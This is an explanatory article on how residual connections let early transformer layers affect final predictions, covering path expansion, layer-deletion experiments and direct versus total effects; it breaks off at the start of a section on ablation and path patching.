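# How residual connections carry early-layer influence into a transformer's final decision

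## How transformer layers add to a shared running sum

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current large language models. It takes a piece of text and predicts what comes next by passing vectors (lists of numbers) through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Its layers have *residual connections*, which add a layer's input to its output, so the layer modifies its input instead of replacing it. A vector that the second layer produces is therefore still a term in the sum that yields the prediction sixty layers later. The same vector also feeds into every layer in between and can change what those layers produce. An early layer can thus affect the output directly, through the sum, and indirectly, through later layers. How much each route matters depends on the model's design, the text and how researchers measure it.

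### From text to prediction

A language model first splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Different models split text differently. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool for inspecting language models, reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The model then looks up a vector for each token, called the token's *embedding*. The largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and embeddings with 1,600 entries. From then on, the model holds one vector of the same length as the embedding at each token position, and the layers modify these vectors.

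Each layer consists of two *sublayers*, attention and an MLP. *Attention* moves information between positions. At position $t$, an attention *head* compares a query vector $q_t$ with a key vector $k_s$ at each position $s$, turns the results into weights, and uses the weights to average vectors drawn from those positions:

$$\text{head}_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W_V x_s, \qquad A_{t,s} = \operatorname{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

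Here $x_s$ is the vector at position $s$, $d_k$ is the dimension of the key vectors, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices. *Softmax* exponentiates each score in a list and divides the results by their total, which makes them positive and sum to one. The condition $s \le t$ is the causal mask, which lets a position draw only on itself and earlier positions. A layer runs many heads in parallel and adds their outputs.

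The *MLP* (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network) applies the same function, $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$, to each position's vector separately. Here $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero.

*Normalisation* controls the size of the vectors. The standard form subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned gain and offset. Many recent models skip subtracting the mean and divide by the root mean square instead.

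After the last layer, the *output matrix* $W_U$ (or unembedding matrix) converts the final vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*, and softmax turns them into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the differences between logits. Researchers therefore often measure a decision by the *logit difference*, the score of one candidate answer minus the score of another. A logit difference of 2 makes the first answer about 7.4 times as probable as the second.

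### The update and its unrolled form

Modern transformers normalise a vector just before a sublayer uses it and once more before the output matrix, as Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, describe. This arrangement is *pre-normalisation*. Number the layers from $0$ to $L-1$, and let $h_l$ be the vector that enters layer $l$ at a given position. Then

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l, \qquad a_l = \text{Attn}_l(\text{norm}(h_l)), \qquad m_l = \text{MLP}_l(\text{norm}(h_l + a_l))$$

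with the understanding that $\text{Attn}_l$ also takes in the vectors at earlier positions. The vectors $a_l$ and $m_l$ are the layer's *contributions*. The running sum $h$ is the *residual stream*, and each token position has its own. The normalisation sits inside the sublayers, and nothing alters $h_l$ itself on the way to $h_{l+1}$ except addition. In some models, Google's PaLM among them, the MLP takes $h_l$ as its input without waiting for $a_l$. The addition is the same.

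Substituting the equation for each layer into the next gives $h_1 = h_0 + a_0 + m_0$, then $h_2 = h_0 + a_0 + m_0 + a_1 + m_1$, and at the end of the stack

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} (a_l + m_l)$$

The final vector is exactly the sum of the embedding and every sublayer's output, each with a weight of one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of language models, treats this equation as central to the field because it lets researchers divide a computation among its components.

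The logits are $W_U\,\text{norm}(h_L)$, the output matrix applied to the normalised sum. They split up in the same way. Kamigaito, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity of Transformer Layers*, write the root-mean-square version of normalisation as multiplication by a vector of scale factors $s$, entry by entry, and obtain

$$\text{logits} = W_U(s \odot h_0) + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} \big[\, W_U(s \odot a_l) + W_U(s \odot m_l) \,\big]$$

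so that each contribution adds its own amount to the score of each possible next token. One complication is that $s$ depends on the size of the whole sum. All the terms share it, so it leaves their proportions alone, but anyone who removes one term changes $s$ for all the others. Barez and colleagues accordingly limit the treatment of normalisation as a mere rescaling to a fixed input.

The formula also doesn't show what caused each contribution. The contribution $a_{40}$ depends on the streams that enter layer 40, which contain the output of every earlier layer. The sum therefore attributes part of an early layer's effect on the prediction to later layers. The number of routes for this indirect effect grows very quickly with depth.

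### Where the design came from

Residual connections came into wide use through image recognition. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported that a plain network with 34 layers made more errors than one with 18 (28.5 against 27.9 per cent on held-out ImageNet images). The deeper network also did worse on its own training images, so overfitting was not the explanation. In principle it could have matched the shallower one if its extra layers had passed their input through unchanged, but training did not produce that solution. He and colleagues instead had a group of layers compute a correction $F(x)$ and output $F(x) + x$, so that the input passes through unchanged when $F(x) = 0$. With that change the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0 per cent, below the 27.9 per cent of an 18-layer residual network, and the researchers went on to train networks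 of 152 layers.

The 2015 design still applied a nonlinear function after each addition, so the stream was not a clean sum. In a follow-up paper, *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) moved that function into the branch that computes $F$, derived the unrolled sum given above, and measured the effect of interfering with the direct route. They multiplied the carried-forward signal by 0.5 at each of the 54 units of a 110-layer network. A signal that crosses all 54 units by that route alone shrinks by a factor of $2^{54}$, and the network failed to train properly. When they halved the corrections too, the network trained, but its error was 12.4 per cent, against 6.6 for the original. Placing a normalisation step after each addition in the original network raised the error from 6.6 to 8.2 per cent.

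The original transformer, however, normalised after the addition. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the architecture for machine translation and put a residual connection around every sublayer, with the output $\text{LayerNorm}(x + \text{Sublayer}(x))$. In this arrangement, called *post-normalisation*, each sublayer ends by rescaling the whole stream, including everything that earlier layers have added. An early contribution still reaches the output, but it is rescaled twice per layer on the way, by amounts that depend on the input, so it no longer has the weight of exactly one that every term has in the pre-normalised sum.

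Engineers switched to pre-normalisation mainly because it made training easier. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) showed in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* that a post-normalised transformer has large gradients near its output at the start of training, so it needs a "warm-up" period of very small adjustments. On a German–English translation task, their post-normalised model scored about 34 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, with warm-up and 8.45 without it. Pre-normalised models reached comparable results without warm-up. The switch also made the stream purely additive, which allows the exact accounting above.

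The name "residual stream" comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), published by the AI company Anthropic. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) credits the idea to a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*, by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. The 2021 paper describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A layer "reads" from it by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding a vector. Since the stream has hundreds to tens of thousands of dimensions, two layers can use separate directions without changing each other's output.

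So whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such cancelling in some MLP neurons, whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights and so would remove the pattern that activates them. They also gave a reason to expect cancelling, which is that space in the stream is scarce. Halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The stream's additive structure holds for any pre-normalised transformer, but the evidence for cancelling was much weaker, and they presented it as suggestive.

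### Early layers and early tokens

"Early" can mean early in the text or early in the model's layers, and the two are independent. Lincroft and colleagues arrange a model's internal states in a grid, with a row for each token position and a column for each layer. In the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", the state at "Colosseum" after layer 30 belongs to an early token but a late layer.

Residual connections run only along the rows of this grid, carrying a vector from layer to layer at the same position. The *identity path* is the route a vector takes through residual connections alone, bypassing every sublayer. From the position of "Colosseum", this path leads to the model's prediction of the word after "Colosseum", not to its prediction after "of". The landmark can affect the prediction after "of" only if at least one attention head moves information from one row to another. An early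 layer's contribution at the final position needs no such transfer. Evidence that early layers matter is therefore not evidence that early tokens do, or vice versa.

### Present, influential, decisive

Anything an early layer adds can have three separate properties. It is *present* if it can still be recovered from the residual stream at a later layer, *influential* if changing it would change the logits, and *decisive* if changing it would change which answer ranks highest.

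A contribution can influence the logits without being decisive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit for "Rome" is 3.5 higher than the logit for "Paris", and that a contribution from layer 2 supplies 1.0 of that difference. If we remove the contribution and hold everything else fixed, Rome still leads by 2.5. If the original lead were only 0.4, removing the same 1.0 would put Paris ahead. Whether a contribution is decisive therefore depends on the other terms in the sum as much as on its own size.

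Researchers have three common tools for these questions, and the Colosseum prompt, which a capable model completes with "Rome", can illustrate all of them:

- The *logit lens* applies the model's final output matrix to the residual stream of a middle layer, as if that layer were the last, and so shows how highly "Rome" ranks at that depth.
- *Ablation* removes or neutralises a component, for instance by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many texts, to see whether "Rome" loses its lead.
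- *Activation patching* copies an internal state from a run on another prompt, such as one about the Eiffel Tower, into the Colosseum run, to see whether the answer moves towards "Paris".

The logit lens is only used to observe a model. The other two methods intervene on it, which is the only way to test influence. Each has weaknesses, which matter when separating direct from total effects.

Even the presence of information in the stream is hard to establish, because it can take a form that the logit lens does not pick up. In one test in *interpreting GPT*, GPT-2 correctly repeated the rare word "plasma" from earlier in a passage, but under the logit lens the word ranked low at the final position until the last few layers. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained a separate correction for each layer to apply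 before the output matrix. In two models with 32 billion parameters, the corrected readout ranked the model's eventual answer first at about 20 per cent of positions after the first layer, where the plain logit lens found almost nothing. A trained readout may do some of the predicting itself, so this result shows that the answer was recoverable but not whether the later layers used that information. Barez and colleagues urge the same care about the many studies, mostly from 2016 to 2019, that catalogued what information researchers could extract from a network's activations.

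Lincroft and colleagues used the logit lens to read the layer 20 state at the position of "Tower" in an Eiffel Tower prompt. The lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. When they copied that state into the same layer of the Colosseum run, the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris", even though "France" was the state's top-ranked word.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that the direction of the copy determines whether an experiment tests if a state is sufficient for an answer or necessary for it. Copying a state from a run that gives the answer into one that does not tests whether the state is sufficient to produce it. Copying in the other direction replaces the original state and tests whether it was necessary. If two attention heads can each supply "Rome" on their own, either is sufficient and neither is necessary, so a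 researcher who disables them one at a time could conclude that neither matters.

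## The many paths from an early layer to the output

An early layer's contribution can reach the output along the identity path or through later sublayers. A *path* is one choice of which later sublayers the contribution goes through and which it skips. The paths are easy to count, but it is much harder to work out how much of the output each one supplies, and for a real transformer there is no exact answer.

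### Three blocks and eight paths

Consider a network of three *blocks*, where a block is any unit with a residual connection around it, such as a sublayer or a whole layer. Block $i$ applies a function $F_i$ to its input and adds the result, so $h_i = h_{i-1} + F_i(h_{i-1})$. Substituting each equation into the next gives

$$\begin{aligned}
h_1 &= h_0 + F_1(h_0)\\
h_2 &= h_0 + F_1(h_0) + F_2\big(h_0 + F_1(h_0)\big)\\
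h_3 &= h_0 + F_1(h_0) + F_2\big(h_0 + F_1(h_0)\big) + F_3\Big(h_0 + F_1(h_0) + F_2\big(h_0 + F_1(h_0)\big)\Big)
\end{aligned}$$

The input $h_0$ occurs eight times in the last line, and each occurrence starts one path. The $h_0$ that stands alone is the identity path. The path from the $h_0$ in the separate term $F_1(h_0)$ goes through block 1 only, and the path from the last $h_0$ in the line goes through all three blocks. A path either enters or skips each block, which makes $2^3 = 8$ combinations: one path through no block, three through one, three through two and one through all three.

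Each block can be either passed through or skipped, so a network of $n$ blocks has $2^n$ paths, of which $\binom{n}{k} = \frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}$ go through exactly $k$ blocks. The path lengths follow a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $n$ coin tosses, so most paths go through about half of the blocks. A contribution from block $i$ has $2^{n-i}$ paths to the output, because only the later blocks can still be passed through or skipped. In a transformer with 32 layers, and therefore 64 sublayers, the output of the first MLP has $2^{62}$ paths to the output, or about 4.6 billion billion. One of them is the identity path, which skips every later sublayer. This count covers a single token position and excludes the routes through attention to later positions.

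### When the paths add up

Suppose that every block is linear, meaning that $F_i$ multiplies its input by a fixed matrix $A_i$. Then

$$h_3 = (I + A_3)(I + A_2)(I + A_1)\,h_0 = (I + A_1 + A_2 + A_3 + A_2A_1 + A_3A_1 + A_3A_2 + A_3A_2A_1)\,h_0$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Each of the eight terms is the exact amount that one path supplies.

Elhage and colleagues applied this technique, *path expansion*, to small transformers that have attention but no MLPs, and they ignored normalisation. For a model with one attention layer, the logits at position $t$ are

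$$W_U W_E\,u_t + \sum_{\text{heads }h}\;\sum_{s \le t} A^h_{t,s}\; W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E\,u_s$$

where $W_E$ is the matrix of token embeddings and $u_s$ is a list of zeros with a one in the place of the token at position $s$. The first term is the direct path from embedding to output. It depends on the current token alone, so all it can encode is which tokens tend to follow that one, as "Obama" often follows "Barack". Every other term is a path through one head from one source position. The attention weights $A^h_{t,s}$ themselves depend on the text, so the terms behave like fixed matrices only while those weights keep the values they had in a particular run.

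MLPs break the expansion altogether, because a non-linear function of a sum is not the sum of the function's values. For example, if a neuron that sets negative numbers to zero receives 2 from one path and −3 from another, its total input is −1 and it outputs 0. If each path reached it separately, the outputs would be 2 and 0, which add up to 2. *The residual expansion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presented a transformer's output as a sum over all its paths, but its author withdrew the mathematics after a commenter, Joseph Miller, pointed out this problem. Miller noted that tracing separate paths through the network is still legitimate.

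Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, worked out what can replace it. The exact sum for a non-linear network has only $n + 1$ terms, one for the input and one for each block, and the contribution of block $i$ bundles together $2^{i-1}$ paths. With two blocks, the bundle that needs splitting is $F_2(h_0 + F_1(h_0))$. The simplest version of their method writes it as

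$$F_2\big(h_0 + F_1(h_0)\big) = w_1\,F_2(h_0) + w_2\,F_2\big(F_1(h_0)\big) + \text{remainder}$$

with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ that add up to one. More elaborate versions replace each $F_2$ on the right with a longer Taylor series, the standard way of approximating a function near a point by means of its derivatives. The researchers can choose the weights to make the remainder small, and in some of their tests the expansion's logits pointed in nearly the same direction as the model's own. But the remainder need not vanish however many terms the series has. The amount that an expansion assigns to a path therefore depends partly on choices made by the person doing the expanding.

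There is one important quantity for which all $2^n$ terms are exact even in a non-linear network. If the input changes by a very small amount, the chain rule of calculus gives the resulting change in the output as

$$\frac{\partial h_n}{\partial h_0} = (I + J_n)\cdots(I + J_2)(I + J_1)$$

where $J_i$ is the matrix of derivatives of block $i$, taken at the values of one particular run. This product multiplies out just like the linear case. Path sums thus describe exactly how a network responds to tiny changes, including the *gradients* used in training, which measure how the error would respond to a small change in each of the network's parameters.

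### Short paths in image networks

*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) introduced the idea of treating a residual network as a collection of paths. An *ensemble* combines the predictions of separately trained models, and removing one model usually does little harm. To find out whether the paths in a single network behave similarly, Veit and colleagues trained a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks to classify the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset. They also trained a 15-layer VGG network, an older design without residual connections.

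They then deleted one block at a time, without retraining, and left its residual connection in place. Deleting any layer of VGG reduced its accuracy to chance. In the residual network, most deletions made no noticeable difference, and only deletions of the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution had a modest effect. Their explanation is that VGG has a single path, which any deletion breaks, whereas deleting one of 54 blocks leaves half of the $2^{54}$ paths intact.

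Further deletions raised the error smoothly. With ten of its 54 blocks removed, the network misclassified about 20 per cent of images, roughly three times as many as when intact, although it had kept only one path in 1,024. (The paper gives this fraction as about a millionth, which seems to be a slip, since $2^{44}/2^{54}$ is about a thousandth.) Removing 20 blocks caused a severe drop in accuracy. Shuffling the order of blocks also raised the error gradually. Deletion mostly destroys long paths. Removing ten blocks leaves about a third of the five-block paths but only about 0.04 per cent of the 27-block paths.

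In their best-known result, Veit and colleagues found that almost all of the gradient reaching the first layer during training came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, or 10 to 34 layers. These make up 0.45 per cent of the paths in this network, while more than 95 per cent go through 19 to 35 blocks. They picked random paths of each length and measured the gradient that arrived along them, which shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks. They then multiplied the typical gradient at each length by the number of paths of that length. As a check, they trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at each step, which limits training to short paths. Its error was 5.96 per cent, against 6.10 for the ordinary network, a difference that was not statistically significant.

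This calculation adds up the sizes of gradients and ignores their directions, so gradients that would cancel each other count in full. The retrained network also had all its blocks available at test time, so the comparison shows that training can work without long paths, but not that long paths have no effect when the finished network runs. The network was also an image classifier, not a transformer. The general lesson is probably more reliable than the numbers: long paths far outnumber short ones, but each may carry so little that the short ones dominate.

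### The Residual Expansion Theorem

Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, put the path picture into a formula that works for non-linear blocks. They multiply each block's output by a number $\lambda$, so that $h_i = h_{i-1} + \lambda F_i(h_{i-1})$, and sort the result by powers of $\lambda$:

$$h_n = \underbrace{h_0}_{\text{order 0}} + \underbrace{\lambda \sum_{i} F_i(h_0)}_{\text{order 1}} + \underbrace{\lambda^2 \sum_{i<j} F'_j(h_0)\,F_i(h_0)}_{\text{order 2}} + \mathcal{O}(\lambda^3)$$

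The order-0 term is the identity path. At order 1, each block acts on the original input as if no other block existed. This differs from its contribution in the actual run, where its input includes what earlier blocks added.

Order 2 begins to correct for that. Two blocks are enough to see where it comes from. Block 2 receives $h_0 + \lambda F_1(h_0)$, and for a small $\lambda$ its output is approximately

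$$F_2\big(h_0 + \lambda F_1(h_0)\big) \approx F_2(h_0) + \lambda\,F'_2(h_0)\,F_1(h_0)$$

The matrix $F'_2(h_0)$ contains the derivatives of block 2. Multiplying it by a small vector gives the change in the block's output when that vector is added to its input. The product $F'_j(h_0)\,F_i(h_0)$ is therefore the extra amount that a later block $j$ adds because of what an earlier block $i$ added. Dherin and Munn point out that this product differs from $F_j(F_i(h_0))$, which would be block $j$'s output if it received only block $i$'s output, something that never happens.

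From order 3 onwards, there are also terms in which a later block responds to the *combination* of two earlier contributions, as the neuron above does when it receives 2 and −3. Each such term belongs to two routes at once, so order $k$ has at least $\binom{n}{k}$ terms and can have more.

This count leads to what Dherin and Munn call a combinatorial explosion. A network of 32 blocks has 32 terms at order 1, 496 at order 2 and at least 4,960 at order 3. If the terms are of similar size and don't cancel, the output can become enormous as depth increases. Dherin and Munn tested this on CIFAR-10 using image networks without normalisation. At the ordinary setting, $\lambda = 1$, a 10-layer network reached 85.2 per cent accuracy, but networks with 100 and 1,000 layers failed to train. With $\lambda = 1/n$, these deeper networks reached 87.5 and 81.5 per cent respectively, and with $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{n}$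 they reached 89.0 and 86.8. Unscaled networks with normalisation reached 89.0 and 88.3. Dherin and Munn suggest that $1/n$ does somewhat worse because it suppresses the higher-order terms too strongly.

When the theorem's formula is cut off after order 2, it is an approximation for small $\lambda$. A standard transformer has $\lambda = 1$, so the omitted terms may not be small. Dherin and Munn also assume that the network's final step is linear apart from a constant, which excludes the last normalisation, and they leave transformers to future work. In a pre-normalised transformer, the normalisation inside each sublayer limits how much that sublayer can add, whatever the size of the stream. The stream therefore cannot explode in the same way, although a small difference between two runs can still multiply from layer to layer.

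### Growth and decay over 32 layers

A network that processes a single number shows how contributions of different orders add up. Suppose each of 32 layers adds 0.1 times the current value, multiplying it by 1.1. An input of 1 then becomes $1.1^{32}$, or about 21.1. Because the layers are linear, this output is exactly the sum of the contributions from all paths, and each path through $k$ layers contributes $0.1^k$. If each layer instead subtracts 0.1 times the current value, the output is $0.9^{32}$, or about 0.034.

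| Layers on the path | Number of paths | Total if layers add 0.1 | Total if layers subtract 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (identity path) | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 32 | 3.200 | −3.200 |
| 2 | 496 | 4.960 | 4.960 |
| 3 | 4,960 | 4.960 | −4.960 |
| 4 | 35,960 | 3.596 | 3.596 |
| 5 | 201,376 | 2.014 | −2.014 |
| 6 or more | about 4.29 billion | 1.384 | 0.652 |
| All paths | about 4.29 billion | 21.114 | 0.034 |

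The identity path contributes exactly 1 in both networks. That is less than 5 per cent of the result in the growing network and about 29 times the result in the shrinking one, where the other paths cancel nearly all of it. Residual connections guarantee that the identity path exists, but the original signal can still grow or fade, depending on what the layers add.

The table also shows, on a small scale, that short paths dominate, as Veit and colleagues observed. The most common path length is 16 layers, but the contributions of the roughly 600 million paths of that length add up to only 0.00000006. In a real transformer, the numbers would be vectors pointing in many directions, the layers would differ, and growth and cancellation would occur at the same time.

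### Deleting and swapping layers in language models

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated the Veit deletion experiment on transformers and found that only the first layer was crucial, and that removing any other single layer made the model's predictions barely worse.

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted each layer in turn and, separately, swapped each pair of neighbouring layers in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers. Without retraining the models, they compared predictions before and after each change on a million tokens of text. The models generally kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original top predictions. The first and last layers were the most sensitive. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic in every model, which then spread probability thinly over many tokens.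 Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, though not in GPT-2. In the middle layers, swapping two neighbours did less harm than deleting one.

Together with other measurements, this pattern led Lad and colleagues to propose that language models work in four stages:

- *Detokenization*: the earliest layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. Attention in these layers favours nearby positions.
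- *Feature engineering*: the next layers build up information about meaning. A simple classifier that reads the stream to tell whether a word has the same sense in two sentences does best around the middle of the model.
- *Prediction ensembling*: from about halfway, layers turn this information into candidates for the next token, and the logit lens shows the model's uncertainty falling.
- *Residual sharpening*: the last layers contain many neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens, which narrows the choice.

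Lad and colleagues present the stages as a hypothesis. The boundaries between stages are approximate and may differ from token to token, and stages may overlap within a layer. If the hypothesis is roughly right, very early layers matter mainly because they prepare the input that later layers need, which would explain why removing them is so damaging.

They also suggest that language models tolerate deletion partly because residual connections create many overlapping paths to the same output, as in an ensemble. That may be so, but the deletion results are weak evidence that the paths are *independent*, in the sense that breaking one doesn't change how much the others contribute. In the 32-layer example, deleting any one layer destroys half the paths but lowers the result by only 9 per cent, from 21.1 to 19.2. The layers in that example are not independent, because each layer's output is strictly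 proportional to what the earlier layers have produced. Deletion does little harm because each layer makes only a small relative change. Swapping layers there does no harm at all, since the order of multiplication doesn't matter.

Deleting a layer may even leave a model's output unchanged *because* its layers depend on each other. Later layers may adjust their contributions to make up for the missing one, which researchers call self-repair.

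To test independence, researchers have to examine the later contributions themselves. Lad and colleagues did this in part for GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B by comparing what a layer adds in its usual place with what it adds after swapping places with its neighbour. The two outputs were usually very similar, so a layer's contribution depended little on whether its neighbour had already run. However, attention in the second half of the Pythia model became more sensitive to its position.

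*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) removed one layer's contribution from the input of later layers and measured how much those layers' own contributions changed. The change was large when the removed contribution came from a layer in the first half of the model, and small when it came from the second half. It therefore seems reasonable to describe late layers as nearly independent, but not early layers, whose influence passes largely through the layers above them.

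Newer models show similar boundaries. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that accuracy in the 36-layer Qwen3-8B collapsed when researchers skipped or repeated a run of layers that crossed layer 6. Skipping layers past layer 25 had little effect on accuracy, and repeating layers 18 to 22 slightly improved it on a set of exam questions.

The results also depend on the form of the test. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compares exchanging two layers, which tests whether their order matters, and overwriting one layer with a copy of another, which tests whether the copied layer can replace the original. When each test was used to choose layers to delete from Qwen3-8B, the choices based on exchange did several times less damage. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two tests led to equally good choices. A model that tolerates a swap therefore doesn't necessarily have interchangeable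 layers, and another model may not respond in the same way.

### Is the residual stream linear?

Elhage and colleagues wrote that the residual stream has "a deeply linear structure", and many researchers have since given this as a reason to trust methods that read the stream or add vectors to it. John Hewitt, in a note on Columbia University's computer science site titled *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, objects that the additive structure supports much less than that. The argument runs as follows:

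1. The stream at any layer is the sum of all earlier contributions, each with a weight of one. In this sense it is linear in the contributions.
2. The contributions are not fixed quantities. Each sublayer computes its own from the stream it receives, using non-linear functions and normalisation, and attention also draws on other positions.
3. If a researcher adds a vector $v$ to the stream at layer $q$, every sublayer after $q$ may produce a different contribution. The stream at a later layer is then neither the old sum plus $v$ nor, in general, the old sum plus some simple function of $v$.
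4. A network without residual connections is linear in its contributions too. Its weights are one for the latest layer and zero for all the others. This kind of linearity therefore cannot be a special advantage of transformers.

Hewitt concludes that the architecture alone does not validate the logit lens or *steering vectors*, which researchers add to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. Researchers have to judge such methods by their results.

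The second and third premises are correct, and the conclusion follows from them. The fourth is algebraically true but omits a difference that matters for early layers. An early vector with a weight of one is itself a term in the final sum, while one with a weight of zero can affect the output only through later layers. For a single run, the sum in a transformer therefore divides the final vector exactly among all the layers, while the corresponding sum for a plain network contains only the last layer's vector. Hewitt accepts that the additive updates are interesting and thinks residual connections very likely help training find functions on which adding vectors works well.

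The exact split alone cannot predict the effect of an intervention. In the 32-layer example, layer 1 adds 0.1 and layer 32 adds about 1.92, so the last layer's share is 19 times the first's. But deleting either layer lowers the result by the same 1.92, because without layer 1 all 31 later layers add less.

The split is a bad forecast here because later contributions depend on earlier ones, even though that network is perfectly linear. Linearity still makes effects easier to predict, because the effect of deleting a layer is the sum of the paths through it, and adding twice the vector has twice the effect. In a real transformer, derivatives give the same kind of answer for sufficiently small changes. For a change as large as deleting a layer, researchers generally have to run the model again so that the later layers recompute their outputs.

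## Direct contribution and total effect

Removing an early layer's contribution takes one vector out of the final sum and can change what the later layers add. The *direct effect* includes only the missing vector, while the *total effect* also includes any changes in the later layers' contributions. The two can be very different for an early layer.

### Exact definitions

Let $D$ be the logit difference between two candidate answers, $c$ the contribution under study, and $c'$ the vector that replaces it, such as a list of zeros. Write $M(c)$ for everything that later sublayers add when $c$ is present, and $M(c')$ for what they add when $c'$ has taken its place. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, borrow three definitions from the theory of causal inference. Written so that a positive effect means that $c$ favours the first answer, they are

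$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total effect} &= D(c, M(c)) - D(c', M(c'))\\
\text{direct effect} &= D(c, M(c)) - D(c', M(c))\\
\text{indirect effect} &= D(c, M(c)) - D(c, M(c'))
\end{aligned}$$

To measure the total effect, the researcher changes $c$ and lets the rest of the model run normally. To measure the direct effect, the researcher changes $c$ but holds every later contribution at its original value. To measure the indirect effect, the researcher keeps the original $c$ but uses the later contributions from the altered run. If the scale of the final normalisation also stays fixed, $D$ is a plain sum, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect.

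Residual connections do not cross token positions, so whatever a layer writes at "Colosseum" can affect the prediction after "of" only indirectly.

### An example with five numbers

Suppose the embedding and four layers of a small model add 0.2, 0.5, −0.1, 0.9 and −0.3 to the logit difference, for a total of 1.2. Layer 3 reads layer 1's output and would add only 0.1 without it. Layers 2 and 4 do not depend on layer 1, and the normalisation scale stays fixed.

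| | Normal run | Layer 1 removed, later layers held fixed | Layer 1 removed, later layers recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Layer 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Layer 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Layer 4 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Logit difference | 1.2 | 0.7 | −0.1 |

Layer 1's direct effect is 0.5, and losing that much would leave the first answer ahead. Its total effect is 1.3, which is enough to change the answer. The difference of 0.8 is the indirect effect through layer 3.

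Layer 3 has the largest direct effect, 0.9. But if layer 4 does not depend on it, removing layer 3 leaves a lead of 0.3 and does not change the answer. Layer 1 is therefore decisive and layer 3 is not, even though layer 1 has a smaller direct effect.

Direct effects add up to the final logit difference, with nothing counted twice. Total effects can overlap, so it makes no sense to treat a layer's total effect as a percentage of the decision. For example, the total effects of layers 1 and 3 already add up to 2.2, because both include the 0.8 that layer 3 writes in response to layer 1.

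### Direct logit attribution

Researchers can calculate direct effects from a single run. Let $w_A$ and $w_B$ be the rows of the output matrix that belong to the two answers, $g$ the learned gain of the final normalisation, and $\sigma(h_L)$ the root mean square of the final stream. The amount that $c$ adds to the logit difference is

$$\text{DLA}(c) = (w_A - w_B)\cdot\left(g \odot \frac{c}{\sigma(h_L)}\right)$$

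This calculation, called *direct logit attribution*, scales the contribution as the final normalisation does and projects the result onto the direction that separates the two answers. In models with standard normalisation, it also subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and uses their standard deviation for $\sigma$. As in the earlier formula for the logits, the results for all the contributions add up to $D$, apart from any constant the model adds at the end.

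The formula uses the $\sigma$ of the complete stream, although removing $c$ would change $\sigma$. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured how much this matters for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small. On 1,000 passages of 512 tokens, they compared direct logit attribution with the direct effect calculated by recomputing the final normalisation. The two differed on average by 49 per cent of the average size of the effect. When they fine-tuned the model to work with a fixed scale instead of normalisation, the discrepancy fell to zero.

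That comparison used the logit of the correct token. A logit difference is less vulnerable to a change in $\sigma$, because the change multiplies both logits by the same factor. Ignoring any learned offset, this can make the difference larger or smaller but cannot reverse its sign.

A more serious limitation for early layers is that the formula, like the logit lens, misses anything the output matrix does not convert into token scores, even if later components use it. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) examined linked pairs of components in a model of GPT-2 Small's size, comparing what the first wrote with what the second responded to. Interpreting the first component through the output matrix and the second in its own layer's terms produced unrelated descriptions, with a correlation of −0.02. Interpreting both in the receiving layer's terms raised the correlation to 0.28. A direct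 attribution near zero is therefore no evidence that an early layer does nothing.

### Ablation and path patching

To measure a total effect, the researcher has to run the model again:

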